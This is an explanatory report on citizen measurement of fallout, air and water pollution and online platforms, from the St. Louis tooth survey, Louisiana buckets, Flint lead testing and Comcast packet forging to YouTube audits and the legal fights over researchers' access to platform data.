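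The August statement was about iodine-131, another isotope in fallout, around the Nevada test site, and not about teeth either. In it, Blumenthal, Commoner and colleagues (1963), including Reiss, took the Atomic Energy Commission's own radiation readings and showed that the Commission had considered only radiation from outside the body. A reading at the limit of what the Commission considered safe could mean a dose of 175 to 1,200 rads to the thyroid of a child who drank milk from cows grazing there, while the annual limit for radiation workers was 30 rads. They submitted the statement to a congressional subcommittee on radiation, while separate Senate hearings dealt with the treaty. They also mentioned earlier Committee testimony on worldwide fallout, so Reiss may have presented tooth results before the signing, but the statement does not establish that he did.

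The fiftyfold figure certainly played no part in the treaty, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their incisors until about 1969. Kennedy and the senators could have known by then of the threefold rise that Reiss published in 1961 and the sevenfold rise that Rosenthal reported in 1963. The Missouri Encyclopedia mentions a 1963 announcement of a thirtyfold increase since 1951, which was presumably based on evidence other than shed teeth.

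Kennedy may well have heard of the earlier results. They reached his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and the Reisses' son remembers the president calling to speak to his mother in the spring of 1962, according to the UNC Gillings School's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* (2021). But even if the findings impressed Kennedy, they did not stop the United States from resuming atmospheric testing that April.

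Diplomacy is a more direct explanation for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war and gave both a reason to revive the stalled negotiations. They had long disagreed about inspections, which mattered most for underground tests because these were hard to detect from abroad. The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Governments worried mainly about fallout might also have exempted underground tests, so the treaty's terms are consistent with either motive.

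There is good evidence that concern about fallout had some influence on the test ban treaty. Kennedy spoke of children "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood" when he announced the agreement in July 1963, according to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*. His negotiator, Averell Harriman, said the treaty would relieve people's fears about contamination of the atmosphere. Commoner later maintained that letters from parents had won over a hostile Senate because the writers could spell "strontium 90" and explain why it was dangerous. This is a leading campaigner's recollection, and the vote was not close. Ratification needed two-thirds of the senators voting, so 15 of the 80 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it.

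The survey's influence is hard to separate from that of everything else people had heard about fallout. Adlai Stevenson had made strontium-90 an issue in his 1956 presidential campaign, Pauling's petition followed in 1957, and the government published its milk readings in 1958. In April 1963 the campaign group SANE took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that drew on a geneticist's estimates of leukaemia risk, as Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science* recounts. The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably also contributed to President Eisenhower's earlier suspension of testing, but the suspension began in the autumn of 1958, before the survey had collected any teeth. The survey probably strengthened existing public demand and made the test ban treaty more attractive to politicians, but there would probably have been a treaty without it.

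The treaty reduced exposure. Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk fell from an average of 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in the first half of 1964 to about 9 in 1967. It then stayed near that level for several years, so Rosenthal inferred that new strontium-90 was still entering the environment. France and China had not signed the treaty and were still testing in the atmosphere.

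## Residents measuring air and water

Unlike the St. Louis volunteers, residents who test the air outside their homes or the water from their taps often have to dispute an official result. A public agency usually measures the same thing already, by a method set by law, and often reports that nothing is wrong. The residents then have to show both that their own result is sound and that the official one missed something.

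### What a bucket of air can show

In 1995 the lawyer Edward Masry fell ill from the fumes of a Californian oil refinery that he was suing on behalf of its neighbours. The authorities told him their monitors had detected no problem, so he hired an engineer to design a cheap air sampler, according to the Louisiana Bucket Brigade's *About The Bucket*. The Brigade, a campaign group, trains people living next to refineries and chemical plants to use the device.

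The "bucket" is a five-gallon plastic container holding a bag made of plastic that does not react with the gases. A hand-held vacuum cleaner pumps air out of the container, and outside air flows into the bag through a steel inlet. This takes three to six minutes. The resident closes the valve and ships the bag overnight to a laboratory, which separates the chemicals and identifies them by comparing them with a library of about 100 toxic gases.

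The Brigade puts the cost at $75 for the bucket, $15 for a bag and $500 for the laboratory test. Public Lab's *Air Sampling* puts the test at $200 to $500. The steel canister that regulators use costs $2,000. At the Brigade's prices, a group with $5,000 can afford only nine samples, so it has to choose when to take them. The Brigade tells residents to sample when they would rate the smell at seven or more out of ten.

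A bucket sample can show which chemicals were in the air during a few minutes of heavy pollution, and at what concentration, but not what people breathe on an ordinary day. Louisiana's regulators instead measured daily averages, by filling a canister at a constant rate over 24 hours every sixth day. If benzene stood at 100 parts per billion for five minutes and at 1 for the rest of the day, the canister would show an average of 1.3. A spike on any of the five days between samples would not be recorded.

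### Why regulators listened, and why they stopped

In *Buckets of Resistance*, Gwen Ottinger (2010) asked why officials took some of the residents' evidence seriously and dismissed the rest. She had worked with bucket groups as both a volunteer and a researcher, and she interviewed regulators and plant engineers in Louisiana. She concluded that official standards both helped and hindered the residents.

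Residents in bucket groups collected air in bags and had it analysed by TO-15, the federal reference method that regulators and companies also use. Officials had many doubts about the sampling. They said the bags were often contaminated, and that people might store them badly or take samples near a cigarette or an idling car. But they accepted the laboratory's analysis, which was enough for them to investigate high readings. In 1998 a bucket sample from Norco, Louisiana, showed high levels of methyl ethyl ketone, a solvent. Environmental agencies took their own samples, confirmed the result and traced the chemical to a leak at a Shell plant. According to the activists, regulators had almost never acted on complaints about smells that had no measurements to support them.

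Using the same analysis also let the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test the bucket itself. One regional office approved a quality assurance plan for bucket sampling in a Californian county, and activists have called the device "EPA-approved" ever since, which overstates the decision. Another office planned to compare the bags side by side with canisters around Houston and Galveston (EPA, 2002, draft). The two methods agreed well in only some cases, so the Brigade's statement that bucket data are "just as good" as official data goes beyond the evidence.

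Louisiana's legal limits on about 100 toxic chemicals in the air hindered residents because each limit was an average over eight hours or a year. In 2000 residents of New Sarpy announced that they had found benzene at three and a half times the state standard. Jim Hazlett, who ran the state's monitoring of toxic air pollutants, told Ottinger that such comparisons were simply untrue, because a sample of a few minutes cannot be compared with a long-term average.

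Hazlett's arithmetic was right. Five minutes at three and a half times an annual limit adds about 0.003% of what the limit allows for the year. In Mossville, another Louisiana community, one sample contained benzene at more than 220 times the state standard, and even that would add only 0.2% if it lasted five minutes. But the residents claimed that repeated bursts of pollution harm people even when the average is low. A limit on the average cannot test this claim, because it is based on the assumption that the average is what matters. Ottinger shows that regulators could use the limit to avoid the question, though she does not show that the residents were right about their health.

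Residents could not afford the official method, and it would have averaged out the pollution peaks that were central to their case. Shell and a neighbouring refinery had the money and did not object to averaging. They paid for a monitoring programme in Norco that copied the state's methods, and then announced that the air met state standards. By then, Shell had already met the main demand of the residents nearest the plant by agreeing in 2002 to buy their homes. The residents' bucket sampling was one part of a long campaign, and it is hard to say how much it contributed.

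Ottinger later argued in *Misunderstanding Citizen Science* (2022) that regulators lacked not only data but also the concepts, categories and metrics for pollution that arrives in unpredictable spikes. *Responsible epistemic innovation* (2022) explains that regulators had a category for a fire or a broken valve at a plant, but none for the bursts of smell that a neighbourhood experiences several times a month. As a result, no rule limited the number or strength of these bursts.

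The chemist Wilma Subra and early bucket users compiled "Levels of Concern" from several agencies' limits and guideline values, keeping the concentrations but dropping the averaging times. A group could then report that benzene was at four times the level of concern. Activists justified this by saying that short bursts of pollution were themselves a chronic problem, while regulators called it a plain mistake. The regulators have a point, since a concentration that is dangerous over a year may be harmless for five minutes. Interpreting "four times the level" requires separate evidence on how short peaks affect health.

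The Levels of Concern are not part of federal regulation, but regulators have adopted crude measures of their own. Since 2015 the EPA has required oil refineries to measure benzene around their boundaries over two-week periods and subtract the lowest reading from the highest. The difference is supposed to represent the refinery's own contribution. A refinery with readings between 3.0 and 3.5 micrograms per cubic metre therefore gets the same score as one with readings between 0.6 and 1.1, although its neighbours breathe several times as much benzene.

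### Lead in Flint's tap water

In Flint, Michigan, residents' evidence could be compared directly with the legal limit. To save about $5 million, state-appointed managers stopped buying treated Lake Huron water from Detroit in April 2014 and began supplying the city from the Flint River. They did not add the chemicals that stop water from corroding pipes. A year later, samples from resident LeeAnne Walters's home contained between 217 and 13,200 micrograms of lead per litre. These levels were alarming, but samples from one house could not show how widespread the problem was.

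In August 2015 a team at Virginia Tech led by the engineer Marc Edwards prepared 300 test kits, and Walters and local groups distributed them across the city. *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis* (Pieper, Martin and colleagues, 2018) describes the protocol. Residents left the water standing in their pipes for at least six hours, then filled a one-litre bottle at normal flow. They ran the tap for 45 seconds and filled a second bottle, then ran it for another two minutes and filled a third. The first bottle caught lead that had built up while the water stood, and the others showed whether flushing removed it. The laboratory checked its instrument with blank samples and known concentrations after every 10 to 15 samples.

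Federal rules required the city to act if more than 10% of first-draw samples from high-risk homes exceeded the "action level" of 15 micrograms of lead per litre. At least half of the homes tested had to have lead service lines, the pipes that connect a house to the water main. Virginia Tech could not identify such homes because it had no access to the city's pipe records. It decided beforehand that if more than 10% of samples from ordinary homes exceeded 5 micrograms per litre, this would indicate a serious problem.

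Residents had returned 252 kits by early September, and 40% of the samples contained more than 5 parts per billion of lead, according to Flint Water Study's *Lead testing results for water sampled by residents* (2015), the team's own report. Forty-two samples, or 17%, exceeded the action level of 15 parts per billion. The team pointed out that even if all 48 missing kits had come back free of lead, 14% of the samples would still have exceeded that level.

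Residents eventually returned 277 kits, of which 268 were valid. Pieper and colleagues compare the results with the city's:

| Test | 90th percentile for lead (micrograms per litre) |
|---|---|
| City, 2014 | 6 |
| City, 2015 | 11 |
| Residents, August 2015 | 26.8 |
| Residents, August 2015, adjusted to the legal mix of homes | 31.7 |
| Residents, August 2017 | 7.9 |

Sampling error cannot explain the gap. Of the 268 homes, 17% were above the action level, and even the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the whole city, roughly 12% to 22%, is above the permitted 10%. Self-selection is a more serious worry, because people with discoloured water may have been keener to pick up a kit. But the sample was also biased in the other direction, since only 12% of the homes had lead service lines according to a later database, which was right about four times in five. Pieper and colleagues combined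 all 32 of these homes with 32 others chosen at random, and repeated this ten times. The 90th percentile averaged 31.7, give or take 4.3, so the residents' survey probably understated the figure that a lawful test would have found.

The reason for the city's own low results is less clear. Pieper and colleagues blame its choice of homes, since only nine of the 96 homes they could trace from 2014, and seven of the 69 from 2015, had lead service lines. This broke the rule, but the residents' sample contained hardly more such homes, so the pipes cannot explain the whole difference. Virginia Tech also criticised the city for telling people to run their taps for five minutes the night before and for using narrow-necked bottles, both of which can make a test miss lead. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan, a partner in the residents' survey, accused the state of knowingly dropping samples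 to stay under the limit. Michigan Public (2015) reported that state officials maintained they had followed the rules.

### Denial and the blood tests

Brad Wurfel, the spokesman for the state's environment department, attacked the researchers rather than their readings. "They pull that rabbit out of that hat everywhere they go," he wrote to a local reporter, in a message quoted by Flint Water Study (2015). He added that a group specialising in lead problems would naturally find one. According to the ACLU of Michigan, he also blamed old household plumbing, not the river. This was partly true, since the lead did come from pipes, but the same pipes had been there when the city used Detroit's water.

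Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at Flint's Hurley Medical Center, compared children's blood tests from before and after the city stopped using Detroit's water. In the wards with the most lead in their water, the share of children with elevated blood lead rose from 4.0% to 10.6%, according to her slides, published by the Collaborative for Health and Environment. Outside the city there was no significant change. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later examined 9,422 tests. Its *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years* reports that 3.1% were elevated before the switch and 5.0% in the first period after it, and that the share fell back once the city returned to Detroit's water. Old plumbing cannot explain why the share rose and fell when the water supply changed.

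*Leaded aviation gasoline exposure risk and child blood lead levels* recounts an estimate, from more than 21,000 blood samples, that the average Flint child's blood lead rose by 0.35 to 0.45 micrograms per decilitre from about 2.3, an increase too small for any parent to notice. It also interrupted a long decline. *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* finds that 5.4% of Flint's young children had elevated levels in 2011 and 1.9% in 2019, so the rate during the crisis was close to what it had been a few years earlier. But a decision by officials had caused the 2014 increase, and residents could prove it.

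The authorities issued a health advisory on 1 October 2015, about a month after the first water results, and Flint returned to Detroit's water in mid-October. President Obama declared a federal emergency in January 2016, and more than $600 million in relief followed. The order of events suggests that the blood tests did more than the water tests to persuade the state to act. But Hanna-Attisha needed measurements of lead in the water to know which wards to compare.

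The EPA, which had criticised the first survey, paid for three more rounds of the residents' testing in 2016. By August 2017 the results no longer conflicted with the official ones. Pieper and colleagues write that activists then attacked them for reporting that the water had improved.

### A rival test

Virginia Tech's success made it easier for others to contradict officials, with or without good evidence. In January 2016, after Flint had stopped taking its water from the river, the actor Mark Ruffalo's charity Water Defense began its own tests with a floating sponge called the WaterBug. Nobody had checked the sponge against an accepted method. Because part of it stuck out of the water, it could also absorb chemicals from the air. In one home it picked up acetone, which the resident later traced to bottles of nail polish remover in her bathroom.

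The charity also sampled water heaters and outdoor taps, where lead collects and which nobody drinks from. It published long lists of chemicals without explaining what levels were normal, and warned people against bathing and showering. Health agencies and Virginia Tech said bathing was safe. The charity's tester later wrote, in an account published by Flint Water Study, that distrust of the government had perhaps led him "to say some things I now regret".

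Members of the Virginia Tech team have argued that these warnings may have made people ill. Cases of shigellosis, a bowel infection that spreads when people wash too little, rose from about one a month in the county while Flint used river water to almost 14 a month between February and October 2016. The link is plausible but unproven, because it rests mostly on timing and residents had other good reasons to avoid the water. After a reader questioned some of the figures on bathing habits, the journal that published the argument, Citizen Science: Theory and Practice, added a clarification in an *Editor’s Note*.

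Both groups called their work citizen science, and both included residents who distrusted the state. The first used an accepted protocol and decided in advance what would count as a problem. The second made no comparison that could have shown its results were normal.

### A correction formula for cheap sensors

PurpleAir sells air sensors for a few hundred dollars. Each sensor shines a laser through the air and estimates the amount of fine particles, known as PM2.5, from the scattered light. Thousands of people have installed one at home, and the readings appear on a public map within minutes. Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements, three EPA scientists, compared sensors with official monitors beside them in 16 American states and found in 2021 that the uncorrected readings overstated PM2.5 by about 40% in most of the country.

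They used almost 12,000 daily averages to derive a correction:

PM2.5 = 0.524 × sensor reading − 0.0862 × relative humidity + 5.75

Both PM2.5 and the sensor reading are in micrograms per cubic metre, and humidity is a percentage. The formula includes humidity because damp air makes particles swell and scatter more light. A reading of 30 on a day with 50% humidity becomes about 17. The correction reduced the typical error (the root-mean-square error) from 8 to 3 micrograms per cubic metre, where the true average was 9.

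During the 2020 wildfires, the EPA began showing the corrected readings next to its own on a smoke map. Residents faced fewer obstacles than the bucket groups had. The EPA already had limits for fine particles and a colour-coded index to explain them, and the sensors ran continuously, so their readings could be averaged over a day. Many gases have nothing comparable. A community station near a refinery in Benicia, California, measures nine pollutants, but national air standards cover only two of them, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Community Air Monitoring is a Portal to Bigger Environmental Stories*. Even for particles, the EPA uses the corrected readings to inform the public, not to decide whether an area meets the legal limits.

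### Louisiana's restrictions

Louisiana's Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act of 2024 bars community groups from using their data to allege violations of air-quality rules unless they collected it with EPA-approved methods and equipment. Supporters presented the act as a safeguard against unreliable data. But approved monitors can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and PurpleAir sensors don't qualify, even though the EPA displays their readings.

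In May 2025 several groups, including the Louisiana Bucket Brigade, sued state officials in federal court. They argued that the act violates their rights to free speech and to petition the government, and that breaking it could bring fines of $32,500 a day. The state's attorney general, Liz Murrill, questioned how regulating monitoring programmes could violate anyone's constitutional rights.

There is a reasonable case for requiring approved methods before the state fines a company, because a wrong reading could then do real damage. That requirement is much harder to justify for a group that only wants to publish a reading and ask for an inspection. A bucket sample revealed the leak in Norco. Officials did not fully trust the sample, so they took their own.

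### Turbines at an AI data centre

Residents and campaigners have begun to use similar methods around the data centres that train and run AI systems. The harm here comes from the buildings and their power supply, not from the models' behaviour. The best-known dispute concerns Colossus, a supercomputer that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in south Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. To get enough electricity quickly, xAI brought in gas turbines, which emit smog-forming nitrogen oxides. Local officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit in its first year.

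In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, had the site photographed from the air in March and counted 35. After the mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running, the charity published thermal images showing 33 giving off heat. The images were good evidence that the turbines were in use, but they did not measure the turbines' emissions or what the neighbours breathed.

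The city commissioned air tests at three sites in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it had tested for. The charity objected that the tests had left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. A few days of sampling also show little about a plant that runs all year. Campaigners raised this objection to the city's tests, as Louisiana's regulators had to the buckets.

In August *TIME* magazine reported a satellite analysis by researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, which found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels immediately around the data centre were 79% higher than before it opened. This fits the campaigners' account, but the area also has a refinery, a gas-fired power station and heavy traffic, so the figure does not show how much of the increase came from the turbines. Nobody had yet measured an effect on residents' health.

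The county health department approved the permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025, with limits on their emissions. xAI had applied two months before the first flight, so the images cannot have prompted the application. But they contradicted the mayor's public account of how many turbines were running, and they gave the campaigners specific evidence for their objections to the permit. Later that year xAI started installing turbines a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators again let the company run them temporarily without a permit.

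## Volunteers measuring online services, and the legal conflicts over access

A resident can collect an air sample outside a refinery without the refinery's permission. Similarly, in 2007, customers of Comcast, then the second-largest internet provider in the United States, discovered that the company was cutting off some of their file transfers. They could record the evidence on their own computers without Comcast's cooperation. Most online services are harder to measure. YouTube and Facebook show each user something different, and outsiders who want to know what other people see need accounts or the help of people who have them. The companies set the terms for those accounts and can close them.

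### Forged packets at Comcast

Robb Topolski, a network engineer, was trying to share recordings of barbershop music through BitTorrent, a system in which users download files directly from one another's computers. Other people's connections to his computer kept failing. He ran a packet sniffer, a program that records the packets of data entering and leaving a computer, and found unexpected "reset" packets. A reset normally means that the other computer has closed the connection. Topolski suspected Comcast, but each reset carried the address of the person trying to download from him, so he could not tell from his log who had really sent it.

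The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked Comcast about the complaints, and a representative said the company did not block or target any application. EFF then ran packet sniffers at both ends of a connection (Eckersley, von Lohmann and Schoen, 2007). It had switched off firewalls and connected both computers directly to the internet, so household equipment could not have been responsible for any interference. The computer on Comcast's network typically received three to five resets that appeared to come from the other computer, which had no record of sending them, and the same happened in the other direction. Some machine between the two was therefore forging packets.

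EFF repeated the test with Comcast accounts in California and Oregon and with several other providers to find out whose network the machine was on. In more than a dozen tests, only connections coming in to Comcast customers failed. This small number of tests was enough because a computer should never receive packets that the apparent sender did not send, so there was almost no background variation to average out.

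The Associated Press ran its own test by trying to download the text of the Bible from a Comcast customer. Two of its three attempts failed, and the third began after a ten-minute delay. The agency's October 2007 story made the practice widely known.

Comcast then said that it was delaying traffic, not blocking it. An executive told the *New York Times*, in remarks quoted in CITP's *Comcast and Net Neutrality*, that the effect was like a busy signal on the telephone. Eckersley and colleagues replied that a forged reset blocked a transfer unless the software kept trying or the downloader could get the file from someone else. Comcast also said it had to manage congestion caused by heavy users, but EFF met the same interference when it shared a 500-kilobyte file after a day of inactivity as it did after uploading about 500 megabytes. Some customers had also complained about interrupted web downloads,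 but EFF said it could not consistently reproduce the problem or blame Comcast for it.

EFF published instructions and software so that others could repeat its test. In 2008 the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany offered the public a similar test that ran in a web browser. The institute found blocked connections for 491 (62%) of the 788 Comcast customers who took the test. People with failing downloads were probably more likely to take it, so the 62% may overstate the share of customers affected, but this selection bias could not explain the blocking itself.

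In August 2008 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, ruled three to two that Comcast had unreasonably interfered with its customers' traffic. It ordered the company to disclose its methods and stop by the end of the year, but did not fine it. Comcast had already announced in March that it would switch to a system that ignored which program a customer was using. In April 2010 a federal appeals court struck the order down because the FCC had not shown that Congress had given it authority over how Comcast managed its network. The court did not reject the volunteers' evidence. By then Comcast had changed its system and agreed to settle a class action for $16 million, with at most $16 per customer.

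### Extensions, panels and test accounts

Packet logs could settle the Comcast dispute because it was clear in advance what a connection without interference looks like. There is no such standard for a list of recommended videos, so groups studying recommendation algorithms have had to collect many people's lists and decide what counts as a bad one.

A browser extension is the cheapest way for volunteers to measure an online service. It runs on the volunteer's computer and copies what the website displays. The Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox browser, released one called RegretsReporter in 2020. Volunteers clicked a button when they regretted watching a YouTube video, and the extension sent Mozilla the video and the recommendations that had led to it. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people installed the extension, and 1,662 of them submitted 3,362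 reports. Research assistants at the University of Exeter judged that, under YouTube's own rules, about 12% of the reported videos should not have been on the site or should not have been recommended.

Mozilla's best-known result was that 71% of the regretted videos had come from recommendations. That is about the share one would expect if recommended videos were no worse than others, since a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time. Mozilla also reported that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for, which is better evidence because it compares rates. But people choose what they search for, so they would probably regret those videos less often however good the recommendations were. YouTube questioned Mozilla's definition of a regret and said that its own changes had brought viewing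 of borderline content from recommendations below 1%.

Mozilla's next study, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), avoided most of these problems by running a randomised experiment on YouTube without YouTube's help. The new extension put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video, and 22,722 people took part. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. For some groups, clicking the button sent YouTube one of the site's own signals, such as "Dislike" or "Don't recommend channel", and for the control group it sent nothing. The researchers then used a model trained on human ratings to count how often YouTube kept recommending similar videos.

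"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the viewing history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. The volunteers were not typical YouTube users, but they were assigned to groups at random, so this cannot explain the differences between the groups. YouTube answered that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics, because doing so could create echo chambers. YouTube was disputing whether weak controls were a fault, a question the experiment could not settle.

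Reports also miss whatever volunteers don't notice. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held workshops where 21 people, who needed no expertise to take part, examined search results, some of which the researchers had manipulated. The participants came to trust the more sophisticated of two ranking systems and missed manipulations as a result.

A paid panel reduces this problem by recording everything on the page automatically. In October 2020 The Markup, an American news organisation, announced Citizen Browser, a project that would pay a nationally representative panel of 1,200 people. Panellists installed a desktop application and signed in to Facebook through it. The application opened their feeds a few times a day and captured the contents. Software then removed personal details before journalists saw the data. The Markup also knew each panellist's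 age, race and vote, which an anonymous extension would not reveal.

In autumn 2020 Facebook told Congress that it had stopped recommending political groups to its users. In January 2021 The Markup reported that panellists were still receiving such recommendations. Senator Edward Markey demanded an explanation, and Facebook blamed technical problems. In June The Markup found that the recommendations had continued. Whether the panel was representative hardly mattered, because Facebook's claim had no exceptions and any panellist who received such a recommendation could show it was false.

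The panel's size and make-up mattered far more when The Markup compared what different groups of voters saw. The panel also missed the Facebook phone app, which most people used, and whatever appeared between visits. Recruitment is hard because few people will let a stranger record their accounts, though it matters who is asking. In *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026), He, Jahangirirad and colleagues surveyed 833 European job seekers about sharing personal data to check hiring software for bias. Respondents trusted research centres more than commercial companies.

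Researchers can also do without volunteers by using software to run large numbers of test accounts that differ in only one detail. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 such accounts and trained each one by playing videos of one political leaning. YouTube then recommended videos with the same leaning, and these became more extreme as the software kept following the recommendations, especially for right-leaning accounts.

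However, the software running the test accounts follows recommendations more consistently than people do. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) instead recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. Fewer than 2% of the participants accounted for most of the time spent on alternative and extremist channels. Most of the viewers already subscribed to such channels or arrived through links from elsewhere, and YouTube seldom recommended the channels to anyone else. The two results are compatible, since the test accounts showed what YouTube would recommend to someone who behaved in a certain way and the browsing records showed how few people behaved that way. But a campaign that relied on test accounts alone could easily overstate the harm.

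### Account bans and lawsuits

All three methods can break a platform's terms of service, which commonly forbid automated collection ("scraping") and false accounts. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that researchers do not commit a crime under the main American computer-hacking statute by breaking such terms to test for discrimination. The platform can still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

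Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, for which thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political adverts they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they had seen them. Facebook's public archive of political adverts left out most of the information on targeting. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook ordered the researchers to stop. They did not, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to the advert archive and to a tool for studying how posts spread.

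Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and cited the privacy programme required by its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers whose names appeared on public adverts. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends. Two days after the ban, the commission's acting head of consumer protection told Facebook that the settlement did not require the ban, and that the company should have asked the commission first.

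AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, ended its Instagram project and deleted the data in July 2021 because it could not afford a court case against a company the size of Facebook, which owns Instagram. About 1,500 volunteers had installed an extension that recorded their Instagram feeds. In 2020 the group reported that a photograph of a woman in underwear or a bikini was 54% more likely to appear in a volunteer's feed than expected, given how often the accounts they had chosen to follow posted such pictures. Facebook called the research flawed. The result came from only 26 volunteers and 37 accounts, and the study could not tell whether Instagram favoured such pictures generally or because of what it had learned from these volunteers. In May 2021 Facebook told the group that it was breaking the terms of service and probably European data protection law, and, by the group's account, threatened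 to take "more formal" steps. Facebook denied threatening a lawsuit.

The privacy argument has some basis. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic whose app collected data on its users' friends, so Facebook had reason to distrust researchers who asked volunteers for access. However, both extensions were open to inspection, and Facebook could have asked for changes to the code rather than an end to the collection.

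In July 2023 X, the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that later counted sexualised images made by X's chatbot Grok. In one test, CCDH had reported to X 100 hateful posts by paying subscribers and found 99 still online four days later. CCDH chose the posts itself, so the test showed how X handled those complaints but not how common hateful posts were.

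X accused CCDH of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Kolodny in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X sued, alleging that CCDH had scraped posts in breach of its terms and used another organisation's login to reach data that X sold to businesses. It sought damages for lost advertising income. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the published statements were false. In March 2024 the judge, Charles Breyer, dismissed the case and wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

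X appealed without any finding that CCDH's counts were wrong, and the argument in the higher court has been about contracts. In EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, sided with CCDH. EFF argues that journalists and researchers depend on scraping and that courts should not enforce X's ban on it against them. The appeal judges seemed sceptical of X at a hearing, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. Even if CCDH wins, it will have spent more than three years defending itself, and smaller groups may prefer to do as AlgorithmWatch did.

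### American visa bans

The US government has treated some of the same research as censorship. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained of foreign officials who acted against American technology companies and residents without authority, in *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans* (Rubio, 2025). On 23 December the State Department applied the policy to five people, only one of whom had been such an official.

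They were Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH; Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites; and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. Michigan Public's *U.S. bars Europeans it says pressured tech firms to censor American viewpoints* (2025) gives the government's reasons. Rubio said the five had led organised efforts to make American platforms punish opinions they opposed. His under-secretary Sarah Rogers called Breton the "mastermind" of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms. She also mentioned his warning to Elon Musk, X's owner, before Musk interviewed Donald Trump in 2024.

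France's foreign minister replied that the DSA does not apply outside Europe. HateAid's leaders told the BBC that the ban was "an act of repression" (quoted in Sahara Reporters, 2025). Ahmed lived in the United States and risked deportation, so he sued. He alleged that the government was using immigration law to punish his research and advocacy, and a judge temporarily blocked his detention, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025).

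Besides measuring online services, CCDH and HateAid lobby governments and pressure advertisers and platforms to act, so the government was right that they wanted companies to remove more content. But Breton was the only one of the five who had held the power to compel a company to change its rules. None of the government's stated reasons depended on whether the groups' findings were accurate.

In March 2026 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members include academics, journalists and charities, sued to stop the policy. The government replied that the coalition had suffered no injury, as Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026) reports. On 14 July Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition, he reasoned that the government may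 have a legitimate interest in excluding foreign officials who censor Americans, but that the policy also covered researchers and fact-checkers, and only those who favoured more moderation.

Boasberg also accepted that the coalition had suffered an injury. Some foreign researchers had stopped or narrowed their work for fear of losing a visa, and others no longer wanted to speak publicly. The evidence came from individual declarations, so it does not show how many projects the policy affected. By late October the two sides were still arguing over the order's scope, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

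### Access under European law

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to some of the data that platforms had refused them. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them as "very large".

Under the simpler of the article's two routes, researchers ask the company for data that is already publicly accessible, such as posts and their view counts. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure, but they can work for either a university or a charity.

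Internal data is available only to "vetted" researchers, through a route that opened on 29 October 2025. An applicant must belong to a research organisation, explain why the project needs the data, and promise to publish the results free of charge. Applications go to the regulator in the country where the company has its European base, often Ireland, which has up to 80 working days to decide. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request.

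On either route, the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Many diffuse harms would qualify, because the law covers effects on society and requires no individual victim. A vetted researcher could also obtain the denominator that outside groups usually lack, such as how many people a platform showed a false claim to. But Article 40 does not cover a grocery app with 10 million European users, which is too small, or software that screens job applicants, which is neither a platform nor a search engine.

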